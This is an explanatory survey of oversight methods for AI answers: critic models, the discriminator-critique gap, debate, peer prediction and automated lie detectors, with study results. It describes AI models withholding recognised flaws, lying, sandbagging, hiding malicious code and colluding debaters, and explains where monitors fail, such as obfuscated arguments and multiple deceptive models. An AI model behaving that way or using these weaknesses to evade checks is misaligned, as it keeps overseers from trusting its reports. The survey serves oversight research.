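A *critic model* reads a question and an answer and points out flaws in the answer, usually by quoting the faulty passage. This can help evaluators because a flaw is often easier to recognise than to find. A programmer may miss a bug when reading code but see the problem at once when someone points to the line.

To measure whether a critic helps, researchers need answers with known flaws. In a test Leike described, someone plants a subtle flaw in an answer. An evaluator then looks for problems in either the original or the altered version, chosen at random. The researchers compare how often evaluators find the flaw with and without the critic.

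The researchers only have to be sure that the change made the answer worse. The original answer can be imperfect, and nobody has to know the right one. This appeals to Leike because he wants to use the test on AI safety research, where experts often disagree about what is right.

*Tampered ML* (2026) plants flaws in the designs of published machine-learning experiments to test whether AI models can detect them. To check that the flaws are real, human reviewers first see the original and altered designs side by side, without labels, and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it was fair and consequential.

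OpenAI used planted bugs to train and test CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least one time in three. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did. The reviewers wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes did not know the software libraries involved.

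Critic models also invent bugs, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but included more imaginary ones. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they wrote more complete reviews than they did alone. They also caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The contractors mainly filtered CriticGPT's comments, often deleting them and less often adding their own, so they would probably have missed a bug that it overlooked.

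These models are long out of date, and today's critics should find more flaws. But the answers they criticise have changed too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise.

Some evidence suggests that even a weak model can be a useful critic. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but the much stronger GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts as a critic. GPT-5.4 stood in for the ground truth, so the comparison would not reveal errors that both models made.

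### Flaws that a critic recognises but does not report

A critic model might detect a flaw but leave it out of its critique. Leike proposes to measure this by training a copy of the model as a *discriminator*, which only has to tell the flawed version of an answer from the original. The *discriminator-critique gap* is the difference between what the discriminator detects and what the critic reports.

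Suppose the discriminator picks out the flawed version in 90 of 100 pairs. A model that recognised 80 of the flaws and guessed on the other 20 pairs would score about 90, because about half of its guesses would be right. If the critic mentions the flaw in only 60 of 100 critiques, it leaves out about 20 flaws that the model can recognise.

A large gap would be worrying, because it would mean the model was not reporting problems it could recognise. A small gap is somewhat reassuring. If one copy of a model hid malicious code in a program, a second copy should be able to recognise it, and a small gap suggests that the second copy would report it. This assumes that the second copy behaves in real use as it did in the test.

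The measurement also assumes that training a discriminator brings out whatever the model knows about the flaw. Leike thinks this is reasonable because training can adjust every part of the network. As a rough illustration, he imagines that a single neuron encodes whether code is bad. If each example ruled out half the candidates, about 30 examples would be enough to find that neuron among a billion. He acknowledges that real networks do not store knowledge so neatly.

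Filan raised the more basic objection that if people rate the critiques, training may produce a critic whose criticisms merely sound right, just as it can with answers. Evaluators who rely on this critic would get better at finding plausible-sounding faults, and would then train the next critic to look for them too. Each round would look like progress, but the critiques might never become accurate.

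Leike called this a "really important, valid concern" and said researchers should measure the size of the effect. They could deliberately train a deceptive model, see whether evaluators with critics catch it, and record how much effort it takes to produce a model that gets past them. Filan replied that a discriminator could have the same weakness if it learned to flag things that only seem like problems. Leike answered that a person can read why the altered version is supposed to be worse and verify the reason, which is much easier than finding the flaw. He conceded that this does not give "ground truth" in the full sense.

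CriticGPT's training partly addresses the objection. Most of the training examples contained planted bugs, and the contractor who planted a bug could see whether a critique mentioned it. A critique that sounded expert but missed the bug should have scored badly. The contractors still had to use their own judgement for everything else in the critique. Planted bugs also cover only the kinds of error that someone thought of planting, which is why Leike wants AI models to plant them eventually.

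### Debate between two models

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. They hoped lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so models rewarded for winning would learn to argue for the truth.

A debate between two models could help a judge catch a false answer without checking all of it. Suppose one model gives a false total for a column of 1,024 numbers. Its opponent asks for the totals of the two halves. If these add up to the false total, at least one of them must be false, and the opponent questions that half in the same way. After ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge can catch the lie by looking it up instead of adding up the column.

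Debate fails if the honest debater cannot tell which part of an argument is false. A dishonest debater might offer an argument with hundreds of plausible steps, one of them wrong. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the faulty step in reasonable time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls this the "obfuscated arguments problem" and describes it as a major obstacle to proving that debate works. A set of debate rules published in 2025 avoids the problem, but only for questions that break down into parts in a sufficiently stable way.

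*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that debate also depends on the two models really opposing each other. If both would gain from the same falsehood, neither has a reason to expose it. Even when a debater finds the decisive point, the judge still has to understand it.

Trials usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Early trials often used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges answer such questions. In consultancy, judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier trial with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant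 evidence.

More recent trials have given human judges harder subjects. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims about the disease after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments about little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and adviser. The experiments had 507 participants in total, and about half of those in each started with a false belief about the general topic.

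| Judges' accuracy, before and after | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both trials, but a single adviser did not. In the COVID-19 trial, people with mainstream views scored 71% with debate and 56% with an adviser. Sceptics scored 69% and 64%, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. In the later trial, the debate group started with lower scores, so it had more room to improve. The final scores were nine points apart, which could also be due to chance with roughly 100 people in each group.

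With a single adviser, people were right 60% of the time on average. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that they were right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth, but only about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. With two debaters, people always heard one of them contradict the false claim.

The comparison favors debate, however, because few people would use an adviser that is wrong half the time. Real models choose which answer to defend and are often right. As of July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published trial with human judges and a leading model in which a method like debate had beaten an adviser that chooses its own answer. In their own chat experiment, half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. This didn't make them significantly more accurate overall, but in an exploratory analysis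 they did better on the questions the model got wrong.

That result may matter most to a developer. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and debate lets judges pick the right answer 70% of the time, whether or not it is the model's answer. Accepting everything the model says would give 90% accuracy, and following the debates would give only 70%. But judges using debate would reject 70% of the wrong answers, and about 95% of the answers they accepted would be correct. They would also reject 30% of the right answers.

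When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having judges discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

Replacing the people with weaker AI judges, which would be much cheaper, gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

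### Peer prediction

Debate still needs a judge who can follow the argument. *Peer prediction* does not, and it needs no ground truth either. It scores an answer by how well it helps to predict what other models answered to the same question. Economists and computer scientists developed the idea to draw honest answers from crowds, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. It works as follows:

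1. Several models answer the same question.
2. A separate model, which can be small and ignorant, estimates how likely model B was to give the answer it gave.
3. The small model reads model A's answer and makes the estimate again.
4. Model A's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first. The procedure repeats this for the other pairs of models and adds up the scores.

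Suppose the small model at first gives B's answer a probability of 20%. Model A has answered honestly, and model C has made up a convincing falsehood.

| What the small model reads | New probability of B's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A's honest answer | 60% | ln(0.60 / 0.20) = +1.10 |
| C's false answer | 10% | ln(0.10 / 0.20) = −0.69 |

Peer prediction scores a model's answer by how much it helps predict other models' answers. A model that lies can therefore lose points even when nobody knows the right answer or has spotted the lie. An answer doesn't have to match the others to score well. Someone who can solve a tricky problem can often guess which mistakes others will make, but someone who can't solve it is little help in predicting a correct solution. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no model can expect to gain by lying if all the others answer honestly.

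In tests published in January 2026, researchers told some models to answer deceptively. They also trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, and then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model that made the predictions had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on the direct verdicts of a seven-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

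Surprisingly, peer prediction resisted deception better when the small model was much weaker than the models it was scoring. It still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the small model, while direct judging did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Qiu and colleagues compare the small model to a juror. The less of the case a juror can work out alone, the more the juror depends on informants, and the more it matters whether they are honest.

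The scores are more reliable over many questions than on any single one. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered the same questions, the honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of them, depending on which models the researchers paired. How well the scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Across topics within each subject, the correlation was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities, and −0.56 for general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy.

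Peer prediction can also fail when too many of the models deceive. In one test with four models, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more models were deceptive. Using a much smaller model as the predictor gave better results with the same mix of honest and deceptive models. Peer prediction might fail in a similar way when models have learned the same plausible falsehood from similar training, because their answers would predict one another well.

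All the judges in these tests were language models with 135 million to seven billion parameters, so the experiments do not show that the scores help people. A score also comes with no explanation of why one answer is better, so it would be of little use to someone who wanted to check the answer themselves.

### Automated lie detectors

An automated lie detector is meant to assess whether the model believed what it wrote, not whether the answer is true. A developer could use one in training and also show its result to an evaluator as a warning.

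Researchers often report a detector's performance as the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUC does not depend on the score at which the detector flags a statement as a lie.

In a study for Anthropic's alignment blog, Hopkins and colleagues collected lies in 12 kinds of situation. They trained Google's Gemma 3 models to detect half of the lie types and tested them on both halves. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking an untrained model whether the statement was a lie. Adding more variety to the training data did not close the gap.

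The detectors seem to have learned what particular kinds of lies look like rather than what lies have in common. Training on one kind of flattery helped them detect other kinds. Detectors trained on other types of lies almost never caught *sandbagging*, in which a model hides or denies what it can do, but training on one false claim of inability helped them detect deliberately bad chess moves. A developer who tested a detector only on the kinds of lies it was trained on would therefore overestimate how well it detects others.

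A larger model, Qwen3-235B, did much better without special training, reaching an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 when researchers asked it about the lies. Models generally did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" But some test transcripts included the instruction to lie, which makes detection easy for anyone who can read the whole transcript. A lie detector also checks only what a model asserts, so a model can still mislead people by leaving things out.

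These detectors worked from text, but some lies leave no trace in it. Reading a model's internal activity might reveal those lies. Leike told Filan that it would be "crazy" not to try, because researchers have in effect a perfect brain scanner. They can measure every neuron exactly at every step, change any value and see what happens. This evidence would become more valuable if models began solving hard problems without visible reasoning.

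The activity of a model's neurons is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because a single neuron usually responds to many concepts and each concept involves many neurons. Leike gives the example of a neuron that becomes active when the text is about Canada. To find out whether it represents Canada, researchers have to try similar text about other subjects, or remove the Canadian references and see whether the activity stops. A neuron thought to represent lying would need the same tests, since it might respond to fiction, role-play or nervous language instead.

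Hopkins and colleagues did not test detectors that use a model's internal activity. They think such detectors may do better than theirs but will have their own trouble with new kinds of lies. The one that Wen and colleagues tried on their model did little better than chance, so evaluators cannot yet rely on internal activity to warn them of lies.

### Whether people follow a good detector

An accurate detector helps only if people use its advice well. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people read short personal stories about events such as car accidents and operations, some of them partly invented. With each story, people saw a verdict and confidence level presented as coming from an AI lie detector, then gave their own verdict on the same scale. The detector was fictitious, and the researchers set its verdicts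 so that one version was right 89% of the time and the other 54%.

With the accurate version of the detector, people reached an AUC of 0.76, while the detector alone reached 0.90. People did better than they usually do without help, but would have done better still by copying the detector's verdicts. With the poor version, people reached 0.57 and the detector 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

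People mostly went wrong by rejecting verdicts of deception. When the accurate detector rated a story deceptive, they moved its verdict an average of 17 points towards "truthful" on a 100-point scale. When it rated a story truthful, they moved the verdict less than three points towards "deceptive". They also changed verdicts of deception more when the detector's confidence was higher. This may be partly because a verdict at the end of the scale leaves room to move in only one direction.

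Loconte and colleagues suggest that people expect honesty by default and are reluctant to call someone a liar. People who thought they were better than the detector at spotting lies departed further from its verdicts. In an earlier experiment that Loconte and colleagues describe, a program classified statements with 69% accuracy, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could overrule it.

The stories in the experiment came from people. Evaluators might accuse a language model of lying more readily than a person, since a false accusation would not hurt anyone's reputation. They might also trust a fluent model more than they would trust a stranger. The experiment tested neither possibility.

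One alternative is to let people decide only some of the cases. Jain and colleagues found that combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence made fact-checking more accurate than using either alone. In the simplest version, the AI's rating is used when its confidence is high, and a person decides the rest. A developer would first have to check that the AI's confident ratings are accurate, including on the kinds of answer where a model would benefit most from lying.
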